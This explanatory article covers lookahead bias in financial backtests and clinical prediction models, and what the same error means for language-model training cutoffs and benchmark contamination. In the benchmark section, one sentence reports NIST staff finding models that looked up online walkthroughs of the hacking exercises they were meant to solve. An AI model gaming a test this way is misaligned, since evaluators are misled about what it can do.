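# Lookahead bias in finance and medicine, and what it teaches about testing language models

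## What is lookahead bias, and which errors is it confused with?

Lookahead bias is error in a measured result that comes from using information nobody had at the time. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether it pays to buy shares in companies whose profits rose over the past year. She simulates following this rule month by month, using twenty years of share prices and company accounts. For January 2010, the rule picks companies by their 2009 profits. Her database files those figures under 2009, so she doesn't notice that the companies only published them in March 2010. No investor could have followed the rule in January. Some of the shares it selected rose in March because the accounts were good, so the simulation shows a profit that nobody could have made by following the rule.

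Financial analysts have known about lookahead bias for decades, and medical researchers encounter it when they build models that predict illness from patients' records. It now also affects tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the text a model learned from may already contain the answers.

### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

The analyst ran a backtest, a simulation of how a method would have performed on past data. *The Dangers of Backtesting*, a section of an online textbook on investment portfolios, warns against treating a backtest as an experiment. A physicist can repeat an experiment and change one condition at a time, but market history happened only once, so even a flawless backtest guarantees nothing about the future. The textbook recommends using backtests to discard bad strategies.

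Every simulated forecast in a backtest has an as-of date, the date up to which it may use information, and a backtest usually has a great many of these dates. *The bias of IID resampled backtests for rolling-window mean-variance portfolios* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the analyst takes a history of *T* periods, applies the rule to a window of *n* periods, records the return in the next period, moves forward one period and repeats. This yields *T* − *n* returns. Twenty years of monthly data with a five-year window therefore give 180 returns and 180 as-of dates. If the database files every year's accounts the way it filed those for 2009, the same error recurs every winter.

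Analysts design or fit a strategy on in-sample data and evaluate it on out-of-sample data, which they hold back; machine-learning researchers call these training data and test data. Holding data back does not by itself ensure that a strategy uses only data available by the as-of date. An analyst who holds back random months might fit a rule on data from 2015 and test it on data from 2010. That test is out-of-sample, but nobody in 2010 could have fitted the rule. *The Dangers of Backtesting* repeats a warning from the finance researchers Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz that people who design strategies have lived through the years they hold back and remember when markets fell, so on that view only live trading is truly out-of-sample.

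Analysts often summarize a backtest with one number, the Sharpe ratio, so that they can compare strategies. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (what the same money would have earned in, say, US Treasury bills), divided by the variability of that excess return. William Sharpe, the economist who devised it, calls it a "measure of return per unit of risk" in *Articles and Papers*, his annotated list of publications.

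If a trading rule beat the risk-free rate by 1%, 5% and 9% in three successive years, its average excess return was 5%. The yearly figures differ from that average by −4, 0 and 4 percentage points. The squares of these differences add up to 32, which divided by one less than the number of years gives 16, so the standard deviation is the square root of 16, or 4%. The Sharpe ratio is the average divided by the standard deviation, 5/4 or 1.25. If accounts from the future had steered the rule away from one bad purchase in the first year, so that it earned 5% instead of 1%, the average would rise only to 6.3%, but the standard deviation would fall to 2.3% and the ratio would jump to about 2.7. Avoiding a loss increases the ratio by both raising the average and reducing the variability. Three years is far too short a record for either ratio to mean much. The uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio shrinks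 with the square root of the number of returns, so halving it takes four times as much history.

### Language models, training cutoffs and benchmarks

A language model is a program that produces text using statistical patterns learned from an enormous quantity of it. The program contains a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight or parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these weights. They first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model further by training it on chosen examples and rewarding good outputs.

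After that, the weights don't change until the developer updates them. The computer does not go back to the training text to answer a question, but whatever the weights retained from that text can still affect the answer.

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest material in its training data. Developers publish similar dates that do not always mean the same thing. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", after which users should expect the model to know less and make more mistakes. For Claude Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, they are five months apart. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's dates for that model as February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the training data. An evaluator who took February as the cutoff and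 tested the model on events of April 2025 would believe the test was clean, even though the training data could include material about those events.

Li and colleagues also estimated where models' knowledge ends by asking each model 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for every calendar month. They looked for the month when accuracy had dropped to the lower level it kept afterwards. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month was June 2026, although OpenAI's documentation gives a cutoff of 30 April. This method estimates when a model's knowledge becomes sparse, and the model may still know individual facts from later months. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to rule out later knowledge. They add that a stated cutoff may cover only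 pre-training and leave out the user feedback that developers gather afterwards.

Most tests of language models involve no forecasting. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that evaluators give to many models to compare them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been drafting guidance on the practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes benchmark tests as a common tool that may particularly suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but that cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. NIST drew on three widely used benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, for a statistical study of 22 leading models.

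A benchmark score is supposed to show how a model does on questions whose answers it has not seen. Contamination defeats that purpose. It occurs when the training data, or material the model can reach during a test, contain test questions, answers or text that gives the answers away. PYMNTS's news report *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes how benchmark data can end up in the training data by accident and inflate the score. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where the model reaches the answers during the test. Its staff found models using the internet to look up walkthroughs for hacking exercises they were supposed to solve.

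Contamination resembles the March accounts, except that a date can't settle whether the information was fair to use, as it can for a share price. A test on a mathematics problem from 1990 is contaminated if the solution was in the model's training data. A training cutoff earlier than the benchmark's publication is good evidence that it wasn't, but not proof, because the problem may come from an older source.

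### Two clocks

A backtest of a pretrained model has two dates to respect, and it can respect one while violating the other. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, put this into notation. Let *t* be the date of the forecast, which is the as-of date, and let τ (tau) be the training cutoff. Then

$$\hat{y}_{t,h}(\tau) = f_{\theta_\tau}(X_{\le t};\, h), \qquad \theta_\tau = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_{\le \tau})$$

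The left-hand side is the forecast at date *t* for the next *h* periods. *X* is the input, the prices or news up to *t* that the analyst supplies. θ is the model's parameters, and *f* is the calculation they define. In the second equation, training picks the parameters that minimize the loss *L*, a measure of error, on the data *D*, which run up to τ. The forecast therefore draws on both the input and the training data, but only the input is directly visible.

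Chen and colleagues ask for "input-time integrity", meaning that everything in *X* dates from *t* or earlier, and "parameter-time integrity", meaning that τ is no later than *t*. Their example is a forecast for January 2010 from a model trained on data through 2015. The analyst supplies only returns up to December 2009, so the forecast has input-time integrity. It lacks parameter-time integrity because training also fitted the parameters to the markets of 2010 to 2015. In a model of numerical series, the parameters will favour patterns that held in those years. In a language model, they may contain the outcome itself, because the training text included newspapers that reported it. Li and colleagues call this "parametric look-ahead bias", and checking the dates of the input files does not reveal it.

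Leaving the forecast's subject out of the training data does not prevent lookahead bias. A model trained only on American shares through 2015 was given no German data, but the same crises and policy changes moved both markets, and its parameters reflect them. Chen and colleagues call this indirect exposure, to distinguish it from direct exposure, in which the training set includes later data on the target market itself.

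They use "temporal exposure" as the general term for cases where τ is later than *t*, and they distinguish it from any gain in accuracy. Exposure depends only on the dates, so whether it inflates a score has to be measured separately. In their experiments, the models with later cutoffs mostly forecast worse. Whether or not the score is inflated, nobody could have made the forecast at the time. Strictly, this is also true of many forecasts without exposure because, as they note, their models' designs did not exist at the historical dates either. A backtest with both clocks set correctly can show what the data of 2010 would have supported, but not necessarily what an investor in 2010 could have done.

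### Four errors

Writers on backtesting use the term "look-ahead bias" for quite different mistakes. *The Seven Sins of Quantitative Investing*, from the same textbook as the warning about experiments, applies it both to using financial accounts before their release and to fitting parameters on future data. Other texts also apply it to the choice of which shares to test. This section distinguishes four errors.

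The March accounts are an example of future information in the inputs. A coding error can also introduce it. If a program uses Tuesday's closing prices to choose its holdings and then includes Tuesday's rise in the strategy's returns, it counts a gain that happened before the holdings could have been chosen.

A fitted model can contain future information, as when analysts use a model trained on data through 2015 to make a forecast for 2010. This error is older than language models. Analysts also make it whenever they rescale twenty years of data by the average of all twenty years before fitting a model, because that average includes the later years.

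Survivorship bias comes from a sample chosen with hindsight. An analyst who backtests on today's members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, leaves out firms that went bankrupt or shrank out of the index and includes firms that joined because they later did well. This bias can occur even when every price is correctly dated and the trading rule involves no fitting, because the list of companies depends on later events. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, cite estimates that survivorship distorts annual returns by between 0.1% and 0.9%. The upper figure compounds to nearly 20% over twenty years. Paleka and colleagues describe a counterpart in tests of forecasting. When a company shuts down in early 2025, newspapers stop writing about it, so a researcher who later writes questions from news articles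 is unlikely to ask about its third-quarter revenue, which is zero. Someone writing questions in 2024 could reasonably have included that one.

Picking the best of many attempts needs no information from the future. *The Seven Sins of Quantitative Investing* retells an example from Arnott and colleagues, in which a strategy with an impressive backtest buys shares whose ticker symbol has an S as its third letter and bets against those with a U. The strategy uses only ticker symbols, which were public all along. Anyone who tries enough letters in enough positions will find a pair that would have made money, and if the report leaves out the failures, readers will think the winner was the only attempt. Evaluators of language models can make the same error by trying twenty wordings of a prompt and reporting only the best result.

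Future inputs, future-trained parameters and hindsight samples are errors in what information a test uses, while the ticker strategy's error is in how the strategy was selected. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine that the analyst had made only one attempt. Tests that used the March accounts, the model trained through 2015 or the list of today's index members would still be flawed, but the backtest of the ticker strategy would be fair, even though the strategy makes little sense.

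These errors need different remedies. If a test uses information that was not available at the time, researchers need to remove it. They can use accounts as they stood on each date, the index's membership at the time, and a model with an earlier training cutoff or events after the cutoff. These steps don't correct for selection, since a researcher can still try a thousand rules on correctly dated records. To correct for selection, researchers can test the winning rule on data that played no part in choosing it. They can also count the rules they tried, so that statisticians can work out how good the best of that many worthless rules would be expected to look, but this count doesn't correct for information that was unavailable at the time.

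Lookahead bias is harder to distinguish from selection bias when researchers reuse their test data. They try a strategy on the held-back years, adjust it, and try again. After enough rounds, the test data have shaped the strategy in almost the same way as the training data did. This is a selection error, because it arises from repeated attempts and disappears when there is only one. *The Dangers of Backtesting* describes it as test data turning into training data, which sounds like lookahead bias.

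Published work often contains both kinds of error at once, and a disappointing retest then does not show which one inflated the original result. Li, Kim and colleagues retested two language-model trading systems, FinMem and FinAgent, whose original tests had covered five and six stocks respectively over six months. Studies of this sort favour famous companies such as Tesla and Amazon, which are easy to identify as winners in hindsight. When the test covered two decades and more than a hundred stocks, the reported advantage of such systems shrank markedly. The hand-picked stocks and the choice of a lucky half-year probably each account for some of the drop, but the retest changed both together.

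## How did the future get into financial backtests?

Most of the documented cases began with an ordinary database. Vendors wanted an accurate history, so they stored each figure under the period it described and overwrote it when they got a better one. The resulting records are good for looking up what a company earned in 2009, but bad for working out what an investor could have known in January 2010.

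### Accounts that investors had not yet seen

An early case concerned earnings surprises. The finance researchers Latané and Jones had grouped shares by how far each company's quarterly profit differed from a statistical forecast. They reported large "abnormal" returns, meaning returns beyond what the shares' risk would explain. Their tests used assumed announcement dates. Reinganum (1981) collected the actual dates from the *Wall Street Journal* and found that the abnormal return dropped "from about forty percent to nothing". He also tested different years, so the drop doesn't measure lookahead bias alone. A pattern may fail in a new period because it was a fluke, or because investors have started trading on it.

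In 1986, Rolf Banz and William Breen tested two patterns that seemed to let investors beat the market: shares of small companies did better than those of large ones, and shares with a low price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by annual profit per share) did better than those with a high one. According to *The Long-Term Price-Earnings Ratio* (Anderson and Brooks, 2006), they suspected that earlier studies suffered from lookahead bias and from samples chosen with hindsight. They therefore built their own database from the 1974–81 tapes of Compustat, the standard source of American company accounts, so that it held the companies that existed at each date and the figures investors had at the time. On these data the size effect persisted, but the price-earnings effect was no longer significant. Banz and Breen concluded that the faults in the earlier data had created the price-earnings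 effect.

Lookahead bias could produce such an effect. Suppose a share costs $20 in January and the company's last published profit was $1 a share, giving a price-to-earnings ratio of 20. The company has just earned $2 a share but won't announce it until March. If the database already shows the $2, the ratio is 10, so the backtest buys the share as a bargain and gains when the price jumps on the news. The low-ratio group fills up with companies that are about to report good news. Company size is less exposed to this error because it depends on the share price and the number of shares, which investors can see on the day.

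Lookahead bias can produce a price-earnings effect, but it is much more doubtful that the whole effect was an artefact. Anderson and Brooks cite a 1989 study by Jaffe, Keim and Westerfield, which attributed the conflicting results to changes in the strength of the effects over time. Eight years is also a short sample. Anderson and Brooks studied British companies from 1975 to 2003 and guarded against lookahead bias by waiting four months after each financial year before using its profits. The tenth of shares with the lowest ratios still beat the tenth with the highest by about 6 percentage points a year.

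Few researchers had old data tapes, so academics used a simpler safeguard, the reporting lag. The best-known version is in Fama and French's *The Cross-Section of Expected Stock Returns* (1992), which matches accounts for financial years ending in calendar year *t* − 1 with share returns from July of year *t* to June of year *t* + 1. For a company whose financial year ends in December, this leaves a gap of six months. Under this rule, the analyst who bought shares in January 2010 based on 2009 profits would have had to wait until July.

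Earlier studies had often allowed only three months after the fiscal year-end, because American companies had to file their annual reports with the regulator within 90 days. Fama and French cite evidence that 19.8% of firms missed the deadline. Of the firms with December year-ends that met it, more than 40% filed on 31 March, and their reports did not become public until April. If December firms were late as often as firms overall, more than half of their accounts were still unpublished when a backtest with a three-month lag began using them.

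Six months is deliberately cautious. An investor who read the accounts in March could have acted in April, but the backtest makes her wait until July. The gap grows to 17 months for a company whose financial year ended in January of year *t* − 1. Fama and French repeated their tests using only firms whose financial year ended in December, which gave every firm the same gap, and got similar results. They also found a price-earnings effect under the six-month rule when they examined it by itself over 1963–1990, though it added little once they accounted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value.

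A lag controls when a number enters the backtest. It does nothing about a number that somebody changed later.

### Figures that changed afterwards

Revised economic statistics are the standard example. Governments publish a first estimate of national output within weeks, then revise it as more data come in, sometimes for years. A researcher who downloads today's series to test how well a model would have forecast the 2001 recession is giving the model figures that no forecaster had at the time.

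As a remedy, Croushore and Stark built a collection of quarterly snapshots of the main American economic series at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which they describe in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (2001). The first snapshot, or vintage, contains the data a forecaster could have had on 15 November 1965. For most variables, as they explain in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (2000), each vintage holds the entire history back to the first quarter of 1947 as it stood on the vintage's date. A researcher can therefore look up growth in 1960 as estimated in 1965, 1975 or 1995.

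Croushore and Stark argued that economists should judge forecasting models on such data. But according to the economist Pierre Siklos, their 2002 study found that a model forecast no better or worse with the current figures than with an earlier vintage, and Bernanke and Boivin reached a similar conclusion in 2003. Siklos cautions that the result may depend on the choice of model and on how the revisions behave. Revisions can matter a great deal elsewhere. Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001 that the Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates based on inflation and the economy's distance from full capacity, produced considerably different recommendations with the figures officials had at the time than with revised figures.

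Official statisticians announce their revisions, but Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009), in *Rewriting History*, found that a widely used financial database had changed without notice. The database, I/B/E/S, then owned by Thomson Financial, collects brokers' analysts' published recommendations on shares, on a scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". The researchers had copies of its whole history from seven dates between 2000 and 2007, and compared each copy with the next over the years that both covered. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records differed, depending on the pair of copies.

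Between the 2003 and 2004 copies, the researchers counted changes equal to 17.4% of the 332,145 records on the earlier one. In 2,411 cases the recommendation was different, for instance a "buy" that had become a "hold". Another 3,965 records were missing from the later copy, 33,335 were new, and 18,059 had lost the analyst's name.

Most of this was clerical. Thomson used a table to translate each broker's wording into the common scale, and when a broker changed "market perform" to something like "mkt. performer", a clerk sometimes overwrote the old entry instead of adding a new one. The next time Thomson generated the history, every old "market perform" rating from that broker was missing. All 1,716 of one broker's "market perform" ratings disappeared in September 2001 and reappeared in November 2002.

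The altered recommendations come closer to lookahead bias. Brokers who adopted a new rating scale sometimes asked Thomson to convert all their past ratings to it, so the database showed ratings that investors had never seen. But alterations made up only about 6% of the changes Ljungqvist and colleagues counted across all the copies, and the rest are better described as damage to the record than as lookahead bias.

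The damage still biased backtests in both directions. Ljungqvist and colleagues took the 2007 copy, which Thomson had repaired, reversed the brokers' restatements, and compared earlier copies with the result. Shares rose by an average of 3.02% in the three days around an upgrade on the corrected copy, but by 2.30% on the 2004 copy for the same period, so the bad data made upgrades look less valuable than they were. A strategy of following changes in analysts' average opinion looked about 7% to 8% more profitable before 2001 on the copies from 2003 to 2005 than on the corrected one. The 2002 copy exaggerated by a fifth how persistent stock-pickers' success was. The findings generally kept the same sign, but their size depended on when a researcher had downloaded the file.

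The proportion of records that change doesn't reliably show how much harm the changes do. *Rewriting CRSP's History* (Schwarz, Walter and Weiss, 2026) examines a change to data from the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), whose share prices underlie about a third of the articles that five leading finance journals published over 25 years. In January 2025 CRSP stopped updating its old file, which assumed that investors reinvest a dividend at the end of the month. The new file assumes that they reinvest it on the first day the share trades without it. This and some smaller changes moved 9.62% of monthly returns by more than 0.01 percentage points.

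Schwarz and colleagues then rebuilt portfolios from 68 variables commonly used to rank shares, each in thousands of versions. The average gain from holding the top group and betting against the bottom one changed by only 0.0034 percentage points a month, and about one result in 200 gained or lost statistical significance. The differences had no consistent direction, so they cancelled out over decades. But the errors in the analysts' records clustered by the analyst's reputation, the kind of broker and the boldness of the recommendation, all of which researchers use to sort their data.

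### Failures missing from the record

Survivorship bias can come from the database as well as from the analyst's choice of shares. Fama and French started their study in 1962 partly because the Compustat records for earlier years over-represented large firms with a history of success. A database may also include a failed company but omit its last and worst return. Anderson and Brooks found that their price source often kept listing a bankrupt company's share at its last traded price, so a backtest would show no loss, and they entered a price of zero by hand. Schwarz and colleagues note that researchers using the new CRSP file still have to make their own correction for missing returns when a share leaves the exchange. One standard correction, from Tyler Shumway's 1997 work, is to enter a loss of 30%.

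Survivorship bias can be measured more cleanly in investment funds, because researchers can compare the average return of all funds with that of the funds that lasted. Carhart, Carpenter, Lynch and Musto did this for American mutual funds in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002). Looking only at survivors raised the average return by 0.07 percentage points a year in samples covering a single year, and by about 1 point a year in samples longer than fifteen years. Funds tend to close after several bad years, not one, so a short sample loses few of them. A longer history, which analysts usually count as a strength, therefore increases the bias. At 1 point a year, the overstatement compounds to about 16% over fifteen years.

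### F-Squared Investments

All of these errors were in the data. In a case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled in December 2014, the prices were accurate, but the backtest used them a week too early.

F-Squared Investments, a Massachusetts firm, sold a strategy called AlphaSector. The strategy held up to nine funds, each covering one industry, and a signal of "in" or "out" determined whether it held each fund. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014), the signals for most of the simulated history depended on a moving average, the mean of a fund's closing prices over the past 41 or 61 weeks. The signal was "in" if the average had risen since the week before and "out" otherwise.

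A 41-week average rises when the newest price is higher than the price from 41 weeks earlier, which drops out of the calculation. Suppose the prices dropping out last week and this week were both $50, and the fund closed at $49 last week and $52 this week. The signal switches from "out" to "in" at this week's close, so an investor could buy at about $52. F-Squared's calculation applied the signal a week early, so it recorded a purchase at $49 and a 6% gain from the rise that had triggered the signal. It likewise recorded sales before the price drops that triggered them.

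The error recurred with every change of signal for more than seven years. The SEC worked out what would have become of $100,000 invested on 1 April 2001 by 24 August 2008:

| | Final value | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | $128,000 | 3.4% |
| AlphaSector, signals applied on time | $138,000 | 4.4% |
| AlphaSector, as advertised | $235,000 | 12.2% |

The yearly returns are calculated from the SEC's dollar figures. Nearly all of the strategy's apparent advantage over the index came from the one-week shift. The SEC (2014) put the inflation at "approximately 350 percent". More exactly, the advertised gain of $135,000 was about three and a half times the correctly timed gain of $38,000, and the final value was 70% too high. Even the correctly timed final value of $138,000 may overstate the strategy's performance, because F-Squared had tried several ways of building the portfolio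 before settling on its rules.

The analyst who had made the calculation noticed the problem by late September 2008 and told the chief executive, Howard Present. F-Squared kept advertising the figures for five more years. It also told clients that the record was "not backtested" and came from real accounts going back to 2001. The person who developed the algorithm behind the latest signals was 14 in 2001. By June 2014, investors had about $28.5 billion in products that followed the strategy.

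F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million, made up of $30 million in surrendered gains and a $5 million penalty. A jury later found against Present, and a judge ordered him to pay over $13 million. The SEC (2019) reported that an appeals court had dismissed his appeal. Virtus Investment Advisers, which had hired F-Squared and repeated its record to its own investors, paid $16.5 million, according to the SEC's *Mutual Fund Adviser Advertised False Performance Claims* (2015). Coding mistakes like this are presumably common, but this one became fraud because the firm presented a simulation as a real record and kept using it after a warning.

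### Point-in-time databases

The usual remedy for late accounts and revised figures is a point-in-time database, which keeps records as they stood on each past date. An ordinary database attaches one date to a figure, the period it describes. A point-in-time database adds the date on which the figure became available, and when a correction arrives, it adds a new row and leaves the old one alone. The entries for an invented company might look like this:

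| Financial year | Profit | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $38 million | 12 March 2009 |
| 2009 | $50 million | 10 March 2010 |
| 2009 | $42 million | 5 November 2010 |

The analyst's query must include an as-of date. The program discards every row that became available after that date, then takes the newest remaining row for each financial year. On 15 January 2010, the latest available profit is $38 million for 2008, because the 2009 accounts are not out yet. On 30 June 2010, it is $50 million for 2009, and on 31 December, after the company has restated its accounts, the 2009 figure is $42 million. An ordinary database would give $42 million for 2009 on all three dates. With actual publication dates in the file, the analyst no longer needs a six-month lag and can use the accounts from the day after publication. The same method works for an index's list of members.

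Croushore and Stark's design stores whole snapshots instead of dated rows. To simulate a forecast made on 1 February 1966, a researcher opens the snapshot from 15 November 1965, since the next one is from 15 February. This is simple and safe, but the data can be up to three months staler than what a forecaster had at the time.

A sound backtest needs a properly kept historical record. An old copy of a database shows what its subscribers saw, including the vendor's mistakes. For that reason, Ljungqvist and colleagues advised researchers to stop reusing old I/B/E/S downloads. They also reported that Thomson was planning an "as-was" version with the recommendations brokers had originally issued. Those original recommendations are needed to backtest a strategy that trades on analysts' opinions, but a study of what an investor relying on I/B/E/S would have done in 2004 needs the old file with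 its errors.

F-Squared made its error after it had obtained the prices, so correct dates in the database would not have prevented it. A backtesting program can guard against this kind of error by releasing data one period at a time, so that the strategy must fix its trades before it receives the next price. Neither measure helps if the forecasting model was trained on data from later years.

A researcher's own knowledge of what happened can also bias a backtest, even when the data contain nothing from the future. Someone who knows that American banks collapsed in 2008 may decide to test a rule that avoids banks with large holdings of mortgages. She can query the database for their accounts as of June 2007 and get exactly what an investor could have read that month. The rule will still do very well, because she chose it knowing which shares were about to fall. Under the protocol by Arnott,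 Harvey and Markowitz that *The Dangers of Backtesting* summarizes, researchers should state an economic reason for a strategy before they test it, and fix the sample in advance. But she can easily give a sound economic reason for the mortgage rule, even though almost nobody was offering that reason in 2005.

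## How did the future get into clinical prediction models?

Hospitals keep records to treat patients and send out bills. Neither job requires a history of what the record contained at each hour, and most hospital software doesn't keep a full one. Researchers who build clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of outcomes such as death or infection, therefore have the same problem as an analyst without a point-in-time database. A few hours can matter as much in a hospital as a few months do in company accounts.

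### Entries made after the event

*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the times in these records go wrong. A nurse checks a patient's wound, finishes other work, and types up the observation at 10:13, entering 8:20 as the estimated time of the check. Another nurse completes a task at 9:12 and records it at 11:31, but the software fills in the scheduled time of 8:00. A backtest of a prediction at 9:00 would use both entries, even though a model running in the hospital at that time would not have had either.

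A laboratory result has at least two relevant times, including when the sample was taken and when the laboratory reported the result. A positive result from a blood sample often arrives more than a day after sampling. The sampling time shows when the patient was ill, but no model could have used the result until the laboratory reported it. Albu and colleagues therefore recommend using the reporting time for a model's inputs and the sampling time for working out when the outcome occurred.

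Hindsight can also affect which patients a study includes. A researcher studying heart patients might select them by their discharge diagnoses, which nobody knew on the day of admission. This resembles backtesting on today's members of a share index.

Some timing errors do little harm. *TWICE* (2026), which presents a model of intensive-care patients, reports that 10.15% of clinical notes had timestamps earlier than their creation. Its developers moved every note to the time when staff first filed it and retrained a simpler comparison model. The average AUROC fell from 0.8444 to 0.8434, a drop about as large as the difference between two training runs. AUROC, the field's usual accuracy measure, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. But the comparison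 model used only the type of each note, so the result is weak evidence about models that use the text.

### Diagnostic codes

Diagnostic codes do much more damage. After a hospital stay ends, trained coders read the signed notes and assign International Classification of Diseases codes, mainly for billing. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and dies after a cardiac arrest. The record shows only abdominal pain on the first day, but the final list of codes includes the cardiac arrest.

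To test how much the codes reveal about whether a patient died, they trained three common types of model to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, without blood pressure, laboratory results or drugs. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions between 2008 and 2019, 2.0% of which ended in death. On held-out admissions, the models had AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that had used many more kinds of data from the same database.

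The strongest predictors included brain death, an encounter for palliative care, and cardiac arrest, which multiplied the odds of death by about 220. A superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest clinicians pay more attention to recording minor conditions when a patient is stable, so even a harmless-looking code can be a sign of survival.

They then checked how often researchers make this mistake. They searched for studies using MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, and worked down from the most cited per year until they had 100 that built prediction models. Of these, 92 predicted an event during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnostic codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this.

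An AUROC of 0.97 doesn't show how much the codes inflated the results of those 37 papers, because Ramadan and colleagues did not refit the papers' models without the codes. Some codes also describe conditions that doctors knew about from earlier visits, such as diabetes. The flag that hospitals use for conditions present on admission isn't an easy way to separate these codes from the others, because coders add it after assigning the codes. The researchers suspect that the problem is at least as common in other databases, but say that they have no evidence for it.

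### Immortal time bias

Information from the future can also make a useless treatment look effective. Suppose that 1,000 patients leave hospital, and that 10% of those still alive die in each of the next two months. After the first month, half of the 900 survivors start taking a drug that does nothing. A researcher later divides all 1,000 patients by whether they ever took it:

| | Patients | Deaths in month 1 | Deaths in month 2 | Share who died |
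|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 450 | 0 | 45 | 10% |
| Never took it | 550 | 100 | 45 | 26% |

The drug appears to cut deaths by more than 60%, but patients had to survive the first month to join the treated group, and everyone who died in that month was counted as untreated. Epidemiologists call the wait before treatment "immortal time" because nobody in the treated group can have died during it. This is a form of lookahead bias because the researcher assigns patients to groups as of the day of discharge, using something they do a month later.

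*The hazard of using the Poisson model* lists three remedies. The first is to count each patient as untreated until the first dose. The untreated group then has 145 deaths in 1,450 patient-months (1,000 in the first month and 450 in the second), or 10% a month, which is the same rate as on the drug (45 deaths in 450 patient-months). Researchers can also start the comparison at the beginning of the second month with the 900 survivors, or match each new user with someone who is alive and untreated on the day the user starts the drug. Randomised trials avoid the problem by assigning patients to groups at the start.

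A Canadian drug study shows how easily the bias arises. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes how researchers followed 22,620 older patients discharged from Ontario hospitals after treatment for chronic lung disease. They counted anyone who filled a prescription for an inhaled steroid within 90 days as a user, and found that users had a 29% lower death rate. But a patient who died in the first week before filling a prescription counted as a non-user, so the comparison favoured the drug whether or not it worked.

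The best-known result to change after a correction concerned film actors. According to *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a study found that Oscar winners lived almost four years longer than less successful performers. But winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis that accounted for this found no significant difference. Redelmeier and Singh, who ran the original study, later compared winners with co-stars of the same sex and similar age in *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses* (2022), and again reported that winners lived longer, by about five years.

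Correcting for immortal time has changed medical results too. *Reducing the effect of immortal time bias* examined whether suvorexant, a sleeping drug, prevents delirium in intensive care, and found a significantly smaller benefit after reducing the immortal time. But the bias is not always large. *Effectiveness of Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir for Outpatients in the Era of Omicron* pooled studies of the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid and estimated that treated patients had 0.34 times the risk of death of untreated patients in studies that addressed immortal time, and 0.32 times in those that did not, a difference well within chance. Patients have to start Paxlovid within five days of their first symptoms, which probably leaves little immortal time to count wrongly.

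### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital records software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

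In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

Besides lookahead bias, Epic's definition of sepsis contributed to the gap. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

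Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked more closely at timing. Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient formally meets the criteria, and their orders show it. The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion. Such an order came before the criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they took each patient's highest score before three different cut-off points:

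| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

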